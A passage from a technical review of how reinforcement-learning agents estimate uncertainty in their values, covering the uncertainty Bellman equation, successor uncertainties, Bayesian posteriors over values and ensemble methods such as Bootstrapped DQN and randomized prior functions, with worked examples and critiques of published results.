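The value is m + 0.9m + 0.81m + …, which equals m/(1 − 0.9) = 10m. Since m has variance 1, the value has variance 10² × 1 = 100. An agent that treats its target as certain considers only the next reward and gets a variance of 1. The uncertainty Bellman equation becomes u = 1 + 0.81u, which gives u = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3.

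| Method | Variance of the value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore uncertainty in the target | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Exact calculation | 100 | 10 |

The supposed upper bound is about 19 times too small. It adds up variances as if every visit brought a new, independent unknown, whereas the agent is ignorant of the same number each time. If m is higher than expected, it is higher on every visit, and nothing cancels. The full formula for the variance of a sum contains a covariance term that the equation leaves out:

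Var[m + γQ] = Var[m] + γ² Var[Q] + 2γ Cov[m, Q] = 1 + 81 + 18 = 100

O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that an environment with a limited number of steps can be "unrolled" by replacing each state with a separate copy for each step, so that no copy recurs. Luis and colleagues therefore call the assumption that states don't recur non-restrictive. But unrolling doesn't make the unknowns independent. Over ten undiscounted steps, the sum of ten independent unknown rewards, each with variance 1, has variance 10, while the sum of ten copies of one such reward has variance 100. An agent that treats the copies as separate also wastes data, because it doesn't use what it learned about a state at step 3 when it reaches the same state at step 7.

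Value networks create a similar problem even when no state recurs exactly. They use the same parameters for similar states, so an error in one estimate tends to appear in the others.

Exploration can work despite errors of this kind. Luis and colleagues also ran a test in seven connected rooms where the agent could walk in circles, and the corrected equation again led to the smallest loss of reward. Such errors do more harm in offline learning, where the size of the penalty matters. In the one-state example, a penalty based on the uncertainty Bellman equation would be less than a quarter of the correct one.

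### Errors that move together

The bound was too high when independent errors cancelled and too low when the same error repeated. The variances at individual states aren't enough, because the answer also depends on how the errors are correlated. Those correlations matter for an agent that explores by Thompson sampling even if every variance is correct.

Janz and colleagues demonstrated this with a binary tree. At each of L decision points, one action leads up to the next point and the other ends the episode. The agent gets a reward only at the top of the tree. The action that leads up varies randomly between points, so the agent has to learn it separately for each one.

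Suppose the agent draws each action's value independently from its own distribution. It has not yet found the reward, so at each point the distributions for "up" and "down" are symmetric around the same number. The draw for "up" is therefore higher at most half the time. Because the draws are independent, the probability of going up L times in a row is at most 2^−L, which is no better than acting at random. This bound holds for distributions of any width, so correct variances can't help.

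Posterior sampling over environments avoids the problem because one draw covers every state. If an agent in the corridor draws an environment where the exit gives a reward, it has a reason to go forward at s₁, s₂ and s₃. If it drew a value for each state independently, it might go forward at s₁ and turn back at s₂. O'Donoghue and colleagues' agent draws new random numbers at every step, and it did no better than random exploration on the binary tree.

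Posterior sampling doesn't need correct variances either, because the agent's behavior depends only on which action has the highest value in each draw. Doubling every value in every draw quadruples every variance but doesn't change the agent's choices. Janz and colleagues proved more generally that whenever there is some uncertainty about the values, a distribution with the wrong means or variances can produce exactly the same choices as the right one.

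These results concern posterior sampling. Janz and colleagues note that correct variances do matter for an agent that uses upper confidence bounds, because it takes the mean and variance of each value as inputs. Starting all values higher than any achievable return may also avoid the 2^−L limit, since trying an action then lowers its value and breaks the symmetry. Janz and colleagues reply that this optimism can disappear quickly in a neural network, because training on some states also lowers the estimates for states the agent has never seen.

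The tree also casts doubt on several earlier benchmarks in which the same action led toward the reward in every state. Janz and colleagues proved that a Bayesian network with a single hidden neuron can solve a tree of any size with this property in a median of one episode, by preferring one action regardless of the state. Success on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that an agent estimates its value uncertainty well.

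### Successor uncertainties

Janz and colleagues' own method gets correlations from a different description of value. Suppose a vector of features φ(s,a) describes each state and action, and the mean reward is a weighted sum of them, φ(s,a)·w. The successor features ψ(s,a) are the discounted total of the features that the agent can expect to meet from then on:

ψ(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ E[ ψ(s′,a′) ]

This has the same form as the Bellman equation, so an agent can learn ψ by TD learning. The value is then Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a)·w. The agent estimates the weights w by Bayesian linear regression on observed rewards, which gives a normal posterior with covariance matrix Σ. From this follows the covariance between any two values:

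Cov[ Q(s,a), Q(s̃,ã) ] = ψ(s,a)ᵀ Σ ψ(s̃,ã)

In the one-state loop, with a single feature equal to 1, ψ is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and Σ is 1, which gives the correct variance of the value, 10 × 1 × 10 = 100. The method succeeds where the uncertainty Bellman equation failed because it stores the unknown reward once and counts how often the agent will collect it. In the corridor, with one feature for each state and action, it gives the correct standard deviations (0.405, 0.45 and 0.5) and a correlation of 1 between the three values, so a single draw of w raises or lowers all of them together.

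On the binary tree, drawing a high value for "up" at one point makes a high value for "up" more likely at later points, since both depend on rewards higher in the tree. Successor uncertainties solved large trees. Bootstrapped DQN, which uses an ensemble of value networks, also solved them but needed about 25 times as much computation to perform similarly.

On 49 Atari games, successor uncertainties reached a median score of 2.09 times human level. Published results for the same games were 1.60 for Bootstrapped DQN, 1.07 for the uncertainty Bellman equation and 1.00 for an ordinary deep Q-network. But on Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for its distant rewards, successor uncertainties scored 0 while the uncertainty Bellman equation scored 499.

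The method's main weakness is that it has a posterior only over the reward weights. Janz and colleagues use a point estimate, a single best guess, for the transitions and acknowledge that this can understate the uncertainty of Q. Suppose an agent knows the reward of every state exactly and has tried a certain action once, landing somewhere safe. Σ is zero, so the calculated value uncertainty is zero, even though a second try might end somewhere else. They also estimate values for only one average policy, which may leave out some uncertainty about the agent's later actions. In the deep version, the network learns the features during training, so the regression has to give old data less and less weight as the features change.

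### What the last layer of a network can represent

Successor uncertainties, like the deep version of the uncertainty Bellman equation, place uncertainty only on a network's last layer. In *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration*, Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues (2020) argued that a distribution built this way generally can't match any posterior over environments.

Let θ be network parameters drawn from the agent's distribution. Their Lemma 1 concerns two conditions, which require the mean and the variance of the values to fit together from one step to the next:

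E_θ[ Q(s,a;θ) ] = E_θ[ E( r + γQ(s′,a′;θ) ) ]

Var_θ[ Q(s,a;θ) ] = Var_θ[ E( r + γQ(s′,a′;θ) ) ]

The inner average is over rewards and next states. According to the lemma, if a condition fails, the corresponding mean or variance is a biased estimate of the mean or variance under any posterior over environments.

The lemma's claim about variance is less secure than the idea behind it. The printed proof moves the variance inside the average over next states, but the variance of an average is generally not the average of the variances. Later steps also treat the mean reward as known, which would make the correct posterior fail the test in the one-state loop, with 100 on the left and 0.81 × 100 = 81 on the right. Beliefs about neighboring states still have to be consistent with each other, and the question is whether a network can make them so.

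Flennerhag and colleagues use a counting argument in their Proposition 1. If the last layer has n weights, the condition on the mean gives one linear equation for each state-action pair, but there are only n average weights to satisfy them all. Once more than n state-action pairs have different predicted values, there are more equations than unknowns. For example, a 50-by-50 Deep Sea grid has 1,275 cells that the agent can reach, with two actions in each, so it gives up to 2,550 equations. The networks they used there had 64 units in the last hidden layer. The same argument applies if earlier layers are uncertain too, as long as their errors are independent of those in the last layer.

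A system with more equations than unknowns can still have a solution, since the features may happen to represent the true values exactly. In a revised version, Flennerhag and colleagues count only pairs with a non-zero TD error, which excludes that case, and raise the threshold to n + 1. The result shows that there is some bias but not how much, so a network with good features might have very little.

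### Spread in TD errors

Flennerhag and colleagues' remedy is to measure disagreement about TD errors instead of values. Each network in an ensemble computes its own error for an observed transition:

δ(θ) = r + γQ(s′,a′;θ) − Q(s,a;θ)

The temporal difference uncertainty, σ, is the standard deviation of δ across the networks. Errors shared by neighboring states mostly cancel in the subtraction. If the average estimate is too high by b at both s and s′, the average TD error is off by only (γ − 1)b, which is 1% of b in size when γ = 0.99. The revised version shows that the average TD error is less biased than the average value whenever the biases at s and s′ have the same sign and the bias at s′ is less than 2/γ times the bias at s. The bias in the variance also shrinks, under stricter conditions.

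But the spread of TD errors differs from value uncertainty and is often much smaller. In the one-state loop, a value drawn from the correct posterior is 10m, so the TD error for an observed reward r is r + 9m − 10m = r − m. This error has a variance of 1, while the value has a variance of 100. In the corridor, both possible Q-functions give a TD error of zero for the step from s₁ to s₂, so σ is zero there even though the value has a standard deviation of 0.405. In deterministic environments like these, σ measures local uncertainty, and some other part of the agent has to pass it back to earlier states.

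Flennerhag and colleagues do this by adding βσ to the reward, where β sets the strength of the bonus, and training a second set of value networks on the total. TD learning then carries the bonus back to earlier states. They train the original networks without the bonus, because otherwise uncertainty would raise those networks' values, which could in turn raise the uncertainty, and so on without limit. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one network from either set and follows it. The agent can't rank actions directly by σ, since it can calculate σ only after acting and seeing the result. The design adds up standard deviations along a path, which exaggerates the uncertainty of long paths, as in O'Donoghue and colleagues' ten-state example.

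In experiments on Deep Sea, the method performed almost perfectly on the ordinary grid and a version with added randomness. Methods based on posterior sampling did well on the ordinary grid but much worse on the random one. Successor uncertainties dropped the most, as one might expect from a method that doesn't account for uncertainty about transitions, although the experiment didn't isolate the cause. When Flennerhag and colleagues used the spread of values as the bonus instead of the spread of TD errors, the agent did worse. This is good evidence that the TD errors helped, and not just the extra networks.

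They then added the bonus to R2D2, a strong Atari agent that trains on many copies of a game at once. The mean score on seven games that are hard to explore was 30% higher than the baselines. On Montezuma's Revenge, the score rose from 2,061 to 5,233, about half the earlier score from random network distillation, a bonus for unfamiliar states. On Pitfall!, where rewards are even harder to find, the score stayed at 0.

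## What is a Bayesian posterior over values when the targets are predictions?

An agent could apply Bayes' rule to the values themselves instead of adding an uncertainty signal to ordinary TD learning. This requires a prior over value functions and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the data under each function. The likelihood is harder to define because the agent observes states and rewards but never values.

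### Two early answers

In 1998, Dearden, Friedman and Russell proposed Bayesian Q-learning for environments small enough to store values in a table. Their agent keeps a distribution over the mean return of each state-action pair, and they assume that the returns themselves are normally distributed. Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, trace this assumption to the central limit theorem. A return is a sum of many rewards, and a sum of many independent terms is roughly normal. The argument is weak where rewards are rare. In the corridor, for example, a return has at most one non-zero term, the exit reward.

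Bayesian Q-learning also assumes that the values of different states and actions are independent, although the values of neighboring states are sums of many of the same future rewards. Dearden and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption is generally false.

Engel, Mannor and Meir developed Gaussian-process TD learning in the early 2000s. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any set of states are jointly normal, with stronger correlations between states that a chosen formula, the kernel, rates as similar. For a fixed policy, the method rearranges the Bellman equation so that the reward is the data:

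r = V(s) − γV(s′) + noise

Here V(s) is the value of state s under the policy. The values of the current and next states are both unknowns, so the data contain no predictions, and Bayes' rule gives an exact joint posterior. In the one-state loop with γ = 0.9, the equation becomes r = 0.1V + noise. If the prior is very wide and the mean reward has a posterior variance of 1, V correctly has a posterior variance of 100, because V is ten times the mean reward.

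This posterior is exact only when the noise is normal with a known covariance. When the next state is random, the noise includes the gap between V(s′) and its average, so the size of the noise depends on the unknown values. The basic calculation also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations. Q-learning uses the highest action value in the next state, which makes the equation nonlinear and rules out an exact normal posterior.

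### A posterior that depends on its own targets

Deep methods usually treat the bootstrapped targets as if they were labels. Van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith (2025), in *Epistemic Bellman Operators*, set out the posterior that results. With the scale of the noise written out, it is

p(θ | D, θ′) ∝ p(θ) exp( −Σ [ Q(s,a;θ) − r − γG(θ′,s′) ]² / 2σ² )

D is the set of stored transitions, θ′ denotes the target network's parameters, and G(θ′,s′) is that network's estimate of the next state's value. The exponential is the likelihood under the assumption that TD errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so maximising it is equivalent to minimising the usual TD loss.

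Ordinary deep Q-learning copies θ into θ′. The Bayesian version infers a posterior over θ given the targets, uses that posterior as the new distribution over θ′, and repeats. But the posterior describes how plausible each value of θ is assuming θ′ is right, and copying it discards that assumption.

Suppose that in the one-state loop the observed rewards average 2, with a variance of 1 in the estimated mean. The value should therefore be about 20. The posterior has a mean of 2 if the target network outputs 0, and a mean of 92 if it outputs 100, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Both posteriors use the same data, and both put almost no probability on the right answer. Bayes' rule doesn't define what it means to use one of them as the next target. If different starting points led to different final distributions, there would be no single posterior given the data.

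### Two repairs

*Bayesian Bellman Operators* (Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson, 2021) argues that these methods infer a posterior over Bellman operators rather than over values. The Bellman operator turns one value function into another by replacing each value with its expected target. A computed target r + γQ(s′,a′;ω) is a noisy observation of what the operator produces from the current value function, whose parameters are ω, and not of the policy's true value. The agent can therefore infer a posterior over operators for a given ω, and then look for an ω whose value function equals the posterior mean of the operator's output.

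With unlimited data, this posterior concentrates on the true operator, or on the closest one the model can represent. The proof requires bounded, smooth models and a single best fit. With a normal likelihood, the method then approaches the same solution as ordinary TD learning. Fellows and colleagues also found that earlier methods compute the gradient incorrectly. Changing ω changes the targets and hence the posterior, but those methods leave this effect out. Their updates don't minimise any objective, so they may not converge.

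For any single ω, however, a posterior over operators contains only local uncertainty. In the corridor, the target for stepping from s₁ to s₂ is always 0.9 times the current estimate at s₂, so the operator's output at s₁ is certain even though the exit reward, and therefore the value, is unknown. Propagating that uncertainty back to s₁ requires another mechanism, such as an ensemble in which each network has its own targets.

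Van der Vaart and colleagues instead defined an operator that acts on whole distributions of Q-functions. One application works as follows: draw Q′ from the current distribution, apply the Bellman operator B to it, and add a random error ε that represents local uncertainty. The new distribution is the distribution of

B(Q′) + ε

They proved that this epistemic Bellman operator is a contraction, which means that each application multiplies the distance between any two distributions by at most γ. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far probability has to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. With γ = 0.9, at most about 0.5% of the original distance remains after 50 applications. Every starting distribution therefore converges to the same final one, which can serve as a posterior given the data alone. In the loop, targets that start at 0 and at 100 both end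 up with a mean of 20.

For a fixed policy, the Bellman operator has the form B(Q) = R + AQ, where R contains the rewards and A is γ times the matrix of transition probabilities between state-action pairs. If ε averages zero, the mean of the final distribution is the ordinary TD solution. Its covariance matrix Σ_Q satisfies

Σ_Q = A Σ_Q Aᵀ + Σ_ε

where Σ_ε is the covariance of the local errors. This resembles the uncertainty Bellman equation but also tracks how errors in different values are correlated.

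### What convergence leaves open

A method can converge to the wrong distribution. The contraction proof assumes that ε is independent of the value estimate, but the two are dependent in the loop. The operator therefore gives the loop a variance of 5.3 instead of 100, as the uncertainty Bellman equation does.

Tracking correlations between values doesn't solve this. Suppose the loop has two actions, the policy picks each half the time, and each has an unknown mean reward with a variance of 1. The correct variance for each Q-value is 50.5. The uncertainty Bellman equation gives 5.3, and the epistemic Bellman operator gives 3.1. The epistemic operator's estimate is lower because it lets the errors of the two actions partly cancel, but it still omits the much larger effect of the same reward errors recurring at each step.

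The normal likelihood is also usually wrong. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 19 simple benchmark environments and tested whether the final TD errors were normally distributed. They rejected normality in every environment, even with the best-fitting mean and standard deviation, which an agent would have to guess in advance. They also rejected the logistic distribution, which has heavier tails. The departures were not trivial, although the tests could have detected trivial ones because each used 8,192 errors, according to van der Vaart's dissertation. Even after rescaling, the distributions had very different shapes in different environments, so no single replacement is likely to fit them all.

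A wrong likelihood distorts the uncertainty. In a deterministic environment, one try reveals the reward of an action that ends the episode. But an agent that assumes reward noise with σ = 0.5 would still have a posterior standard deviation of 0.1 after 25 tries, because it treats identical observations as noisy ones that happen to agree.

Q-learning overestimates here too, because it chooses the highest value. Suppose both actions in the loop are truly worth 0, and each application of the operator adds independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The larger of two such errors averages 0.56. This excess feeds into the next target, so the average of the highest value settles at 0.56/(1 − 0.9) = 5.6. The result about the mean does not prevent this, because it covers only a fixed policy.

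Van der Vaart and colleagues confirmed the bias in a random environment with 30 states and five actions. They gave the agents the true rewards and transition probabilities plus artificial noise, so that only the method could cause errors. The predicted values exceeded what a Thompson-sampling agent earned, and the gap grew in proportion to the noise. Drawing two independent Q-functions, one to choose the next action and the other to evaluate it, removed the bias. The team conjectured, but did not prove, that this version also converges.

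### Posteriors over network parameters

Computing the exact posterior over all of a neural network's parameters is impractical. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (EVE) uses a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution around the trained parameters. The width of this distribution depends on the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the data constrain each parameter. If small changes to a parameter would make the observed returns much less likely, its Fisher information is high and its variance is low.

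The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, so the agent stores only the diagonal, with one number Fᵢ for each parameter. It can then draw a sample cheaply:

θᵢ(sample) = θᵢ + zᵢ / √(nωFᵢ)

Here zᵢ is a standard normal random number, n is the number of transitions observed, and ω is an adjustable exploration scale (not the ω in the Bellman operators). Quadrupling the data halves the spread. The agent acts on one sample for a whole episode. It also draws samples to compute its targets, which passes uncertainty back from later states.

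On bsuite, a benchmark with 468 task variations, the agent performed about as well as an ensemble of 20 networks with a twentieth of the parameters. On a 30-by-30 Deep Sea grid, it reached the reward in more than 70% of 10,000 episodes, while an ordinary deep Q-network failed to solve the task. Exploration became much worse when the agent computed its targets from the trained parameters instead of a sample, which is good evidence that passing uncertainty through the targets matters for exploration.

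The evidence about the size of the uncertainty is weaker. After 100 episodes of random actions on Deep Sea, the estimated uncertainty was generally lower in states the agent had visited more often, as it should be. But the researchers tuned the exploration settings over powers of ten from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10¹⁰ and found that values of ω from 1 to 100 worked well, a range over which the spread of the sampled parameters changes by a factor of ten. Good exploration therefore doesn't show which spread, if any, is right.

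Langevin methods avoid assuming that the posterior is normal. They add random noise ξ to each training step:

θ ← θ − η∇U(θ) + √(2η) ξ

U is the negative logarithm of the posterior density, ∇U is its gradient and η is the step size. The gradient term moves the parameters toward values with higher posterior density, while the noise keeps them from settling at the maximum. With small steps and enough time, the fraction of time the parameters spend in each region approximately matches that region's posterior probability. Langevin DQN and LMCDQN apply this idea to Q-learning, where the targets keep changing while the sampler runs, so it has to track a changing distribution.

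Van der Vaart tested whether the posterior from a related sampler helps an agent, using momentum and running ten copies of the sampler in parallel. The test raised the posterior density to the power 1/T and varied the temperature T. T = 1 leaves the posterior unchanged, lower values make it narrower, and T = 0 leaves only the best-fitting parameters found by each copy. If the prior and likelihood were right, T = 1 should do best. But lower temperatures gave higher rewards on four MinAtar games, including the one used to tune the agent at T = 1. Even on Deep Sea, which demands exploration, an ensemble of ten best-fitting networks beat the posterior.

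Part of the problem was the usual normal prior, which implies fewer very large and very small weights than trained networks had. Switching to a Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, improved the rewards at T = 1. A prior fitted to networks trained on other tasks improved them further and nearly closed the gap between temperatures on three of the four games.

A likelihood that describes the TD errors more realistically can produce a worse agent. Van der Vaart fitted a flexible distribution to the TD errors of a trained agent and used it as the likelihood for a new agent. On three games, T = 1 then beat T = 0, as theory predicts, but both did far worse than with the inaccurate normal likelihood. On the fourth game, the agent learned nothing. The likelihood is also a training loss, and one with a sharp peak is hard to optimise, especially early in training when TD errors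 are still large.

The dissertation concludes that Bayesian model-free methods rarely outperform non-Bayesian ones. Van der Vaart suggests that Bayesian methods may suit model-based learning better, because a model of the environment provides a natural likelihood for the observed transitions. These experiments measured reward but did not directly check how close the samples were to the true posterior.

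### Acting on beliefs that will change

Even a correct posterior over values doesn't determine how an agent should explore. An agent using Thompson sampling acts as if one sampled environment were true, so it never chooses an action in order to learn. A Bayes-optimal policy maximises the expected return averaged over all the environments the agent considers possible, and accounts for how future observations would change the agent's beliefs. Its actions depend on the whole history of states, actions and rewards, because those beliefs do.

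*Bayesian Exploration Networks* (Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2024) proves that some earlier model-free methods can't learn such a policy, however much computation they use. Its example is the tiger problem, in which a tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −500, and opening the other gives 10. The agent then returns to the start, and the tiger and gold stay where they are. Listening gives a reward of −1 and a hint about the tiger's location that is usually right.

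An agent that knew where the tiger was would never need to listen. A policy that mixes the best policies for the two possible environments therefore opens a door at random. With γ = 0.9, the right door leads to a return of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, and the wrong one to −500 + 0.9 × 100 = −410, for an average of −155. Listening forever would cost only 10. (The published proof gives −27.5 instead of −155 because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

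The proof covers agents that mix or sample policies in this way. An agent that averaged Q-values over the two environments would listen, because it would value listening at −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89. But that value is based on the false assumption that the agent will know where the tiger is after any action. If the agent could also wait, with a reward of 0, it would value waiting at 90 and wait forever.

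Fellows and colleagues argue that a model-free agent can nevertheless be Bayes-optimal. Let h be the history so far and h′ the history one step later. The agent needs only the average of one number,

b = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(h′,a′)

Averaging b over its own distribution gives the same result as averaging it over all possible rewards and next states. So the agent can learn the one-dimensional distribution of b instead of predicting an entire next state. This could greatly reduce the number of samples needed. By one standard estimate, estimating a density to a given accuracy takes 19 samples in two dimensions and 842,000 in ten.

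This argument has a gap, because b can contain less information about the environment than the reward and next state do. At the start of the tiger problem, hints of "left" and "right" point to opposite doors but are equally useful, so they produce the same b. An agent that updated its beliefs only from the probability of b would learn nothing from the first hint. The tiger experiment avoided this difficulty by calculating the exact posterior from the number of hints for each door.

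The Bayesian exploration network has three parts. A recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, estimates Q from the history. A second network represents the distribution of b, and a third approximates the posterior over the second network's parameters. The second and third are normalizing flows, which turn simple random noise into flexible distributions.

The main test was a search-and-rescue task on a 7-by-7 grid, with four victims and eight hazards behind doors around the edge. The reward is 10 for finding a victim, −100 for opening a door to a hazard, and −1 for listening, which gives noisy signals about the distances to victims and hazards. Without prior knowledge, an ensemble agent with random priors did better than PPO with a recurrent network, but only the exploration network learned to listen. In a version with training on related simulations, the exploration network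 and a variant that couldn't use history rescued similar numbers of victims, but the variant hit about ten times as many hazards.

This comparison shows that remembering what the agent has heard matters, but it doesn't show how much the Bayesian parts contribute. PPO had a memory but no posterior, and the variant without memory kept the other networks. Comparing against a recurrent agent that had the same training on related simulations but no posterior would have been more informative.

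Conditioning on histories takes a lot of computation. With five actions and 245 steps per episode, the search task has about 10¹⁷¹ possible action sequences, not counting observations. The exploration network compresses each history into 64 numbers, shortens long histories, and takes only a limited number of training steps after each observation. The claim of Bayes-optimality holds only when that training is complete. On the tiger problem, 20 training steps brought the agent close to the best possible policy. However, the search task's 7-by-7 grid is far smaller than the tasks for which researchers use deep reinforcement learning.

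Bayes-optimality also depends on the prior, so an agent that assigns zero probability to a kind of hazard has no reason to look for it. Q(h,a) averages over the agent's beliefs, so it can lead to the right action without showing how uncertain the value is. An alarm would need a separate measure of spread.

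## How well does disagreement among value networks measure ignorance?

Disagreement within an ensemble of value networks is the most widely used measure of spread, and it needs no explicit posterior. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) describe the aim as drawing value functions from a proxy for the posterior. How close an ensemble comes to this depends on what makes its networks differ and on how the training targets change those differences.

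### Several heads, one per episode

Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) introduced the best-known ensemble agent in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*. Bootstrapped DQN keeps K estimates of the Q-function, called heads. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and takes the action that head values most until the episode ends. It stores every transition in a shared memory, along with a coin flip for each head that decides whether the head may train on it. With a fair coin, each head learns from a different random half of the data. The name refers to the statistical bootstrap, which resamples a dataset to see how much an estimate varies, not to bootstrapped targets. Each head also has its own target network, so its targets use no other head's predictions.

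Following one head for a whole episode imitates Thompson sampling. Osband and colleagues tested this method on chains of states with the large reward at the far end. Versions that switched heads at every step, or followed the heads' majority vote, failed on long chains despite using the same network architecture.

On 49 Atari games, an agent with ten heads reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than an ordinary deep Q-network. Performance was similar whatever share of the data each head received, so Osband and colleagues dropped the resampling and trained every head on all the data. The heads also shared the layers that process the screen image, which kept the extra running time below 20%. They differed because their separate layers started with different random parameters. Separate targets can amplify small initial differences, because each head keeps refitting to its own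 predictions. Osband and colleagues warned that random starting parameters would not provide enough diversity in every environment.

### The Deep Sea test

The standard test for this kind of exploration is Deep Sea, the grid on which Luis and colleagues tested their corrected equation. On an N-by-N grid, each move right subtracts 0.01/N from the return and reaching the far corner adds 1, so always moving right yields 0.99, while every other policy yields zero or less. An agent that acts at random needs about 2^N episodes to find the reward, or about 10¹⁸ for N = 60.

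Two details make the test harder to pass by accident. The action that moves the agent right varies randomly from cell to cell, so the agent can't succeed by always preferring one action, the shortcut that Janz and colleagues found in earlier benchmarks. The network also receives a separate input for each cell, which doesn't indicate which cells are neighbors. Among the agents that *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared on Deep Sea, only Bootstrapped DQN scored well.

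The agent can reach an unvisited cell if some head overestimates that cell's value, so no head has to start with the right policy, which would be exponentially unlikely. TD learning passes the overestimate back to earlier cells through that head's own targets, and the agent goes to the unvisited cell the next time it follows that head. If the cell turns out to be worthless, the new data correct the estimate.

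### When every network predicts zero

This mechanism fails if no head overrates anything. Before the agent first reaches the corner, every reward in its memory is zero or slightly negative. Networks with the same design, and with starting parameters drawn from the same distribution, may all fit these data by predicting about zero everywhere, including in cells the agent has never visited. Resampling can't prevent this, because any random half of the data also contains only rewards that are zero or slightly negative.

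*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* offers a remedy. Each network's prediction becomes the sum of a trainable part fₖ and a prior function pₖ, a second network with random parameters that never change. The loss applies to the sum:

Lₖ = Σ [ r + γ maxₐ′ (fₖ⁻ + pₖ)(s′,a′) − (fₖ + pₖ)(s,a) ]²

Here fₖ⁻ is the target copy of the trainable part, fₖ. Where there are data, fₖ learns to cancel what pₖ adds, so the networks agree. Elsewhere fₖ need not cancel pₖ, so the networks' predictions can stay different.

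For linear models with normal noise, the paper proves that this procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, provided that each network trains on targets with fresh random noise added and with a suitable penalty on large weights in fₖ. The simplest case is a single unknown number with a prior variance of 1, observed n times with noise of variance 1. The trained sum works out as

(prior draw + sum of the n noisy targets) / (n + 1)

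After nine observations, the added noise contributes 9/100 to the variance and the prior draw contributes 1/100, which add up to the correct posterior variance of 0.1. Without the prior draw, the variance would be 0.09, which is nearly right. But before the first observation, the correct variance is 1, and an ensemble without prior draws would give 0, because resampling or added noise can represent uncertainty only about things the agent has already observed.

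In the paper's experiments on Deep Sea, ensembles of 20 networks with prior functions solved grids of up to 60 by 60, and learning time grew roughly as N³ for an N by N grid. Ensembles without prior functions did better than random exploration but failed on large grids. Replacing the prior functions with a penalty that pulls each network's parameters toward their random starting values gave little or no benefit, even though the two approaches are equivalent in a linear model. On a task where the agent must swing up a pole and balance it, and is penalized slightly for moving, only the ensemble with prior functions ever earned a positive reward.

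The designer, however, chooses how much the networks disagree where there are no data. The right standard deviation for the corridor's untried exit is 0.5, but an ensemble will give roughly the standard deviation of its prior functions, whether that is 0.1 or 10. In the experiments, this scale was tuned for performance.

The spread can also disappear where there is no data. Diaz-Bone and colleagues fitted ten networks to a curve with data in separate clusters. The spread collapsed in the gaps between clusters, both for a plain ensemble and for one whose prior functions were ordinary random networks. Those prior functions were close to straight lines, so a trainable network that cancels one on both sides of a gap is likely to cancel it in the middle too. The spread remained in the gaps when the prior functions were built from random waves.

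Bootstrapped targets cause a further problem. Rearranging the loss shows that the trainable part learns as if the reward were

r + γpₖ(s′,a′) − pₖ(s,a)

If the reward is 0, the discount factor is 0.9 and the prior function gives 0.5 now and −0.3 at the next step, the trainable part is trained on a reward of −0.77. For a real network, this change acts like noise in the reward, though a perfect learner would undo it exactly. Diaz-Bone and colleagues used separate networks for the reward and the prior functions. On a simulated cart and pole, this brought value estimates closer to Monte Carlo returns and made the uncertainty follow the actual errors more closely.

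### Separate targets or a shared one

Training each network on its own targets keeps the networks different and also carries their disagreement back to earlier states. Suppose two networks value the corridor's untried exit at 1 and 0. With separate targets, their values for going forward from s₁ become 0.81 and 0, which gives the correct standard deviation of 0.405. If both train on the average of the two targets, both values become 0.405 and the disagreement at s₁ disappears.

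Offline agents often use a lower confidence bound, the mean of the networks' values minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Many methods build this caution into a single target for all the networks. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, compared that design with separate targets:

Independent targets: yᵢ = r + γQᵢ(s′,a′)

Shared target: y = r + γ[ meanⱼ Qⱼ(s′,a′) − stdⱼ Qⱼ(s′,a′) ]

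Here std is the standard deviation across the networks. In both designs, the final estimate is the mean of the trained networks minus their standard deviation.

In the corridor, the two designs give the same bound at s₁. With independent targets, it is 0.405 − 0.405 = 0. With the shared target, the exit has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so both networks learn a value of 0 at s₂ and s₁. But the shared target builds the penalty for uncertainty into the learned values, so the networks no longer disagree at s₁ and an alarm based on disagreement would not go off there.

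### How a cautious target can raise a value

The corridor stores each value separately. In a neural network, training on one input also changes the predictions for others, and the neural tangent kernel measures this influence. It is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output at two inputs:

K(x,x̃) = ∇Q(x;θ) · ∇Q(x̃;θ)

A training step that raises the prediction at x̃ also raises the prediction at x if the kernel between the two inputs is positive, and lowers it if the kernel is negative. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel is the same for every random initialization and stays fixed during training, so we can write down exactly what the trained network predicts.

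Let Y be the list of targets for all recorded transitions. Once network i has fitted them, its values at the next states (with the policy's actions) are

CY + dᵢ

The matrix C, which depends only on the kernel, gives the weight of each target in each prediction. The term dᵢ is what remains of the network's random starting function. The next round of targets contains these values, multiplied by γ, so repeated training applies C again and again. With M = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, the amounts that the two designs subtract from the ordinary value estimate are

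Independent targets: std(Mdᵢ)

Shared target: M std(dᵢ)

A standard deviation is never negative, so independent targets never produce a bonus. The shared target multiplies the standard deviations by M, and some of the weights in M may be negative, so it could produce one.

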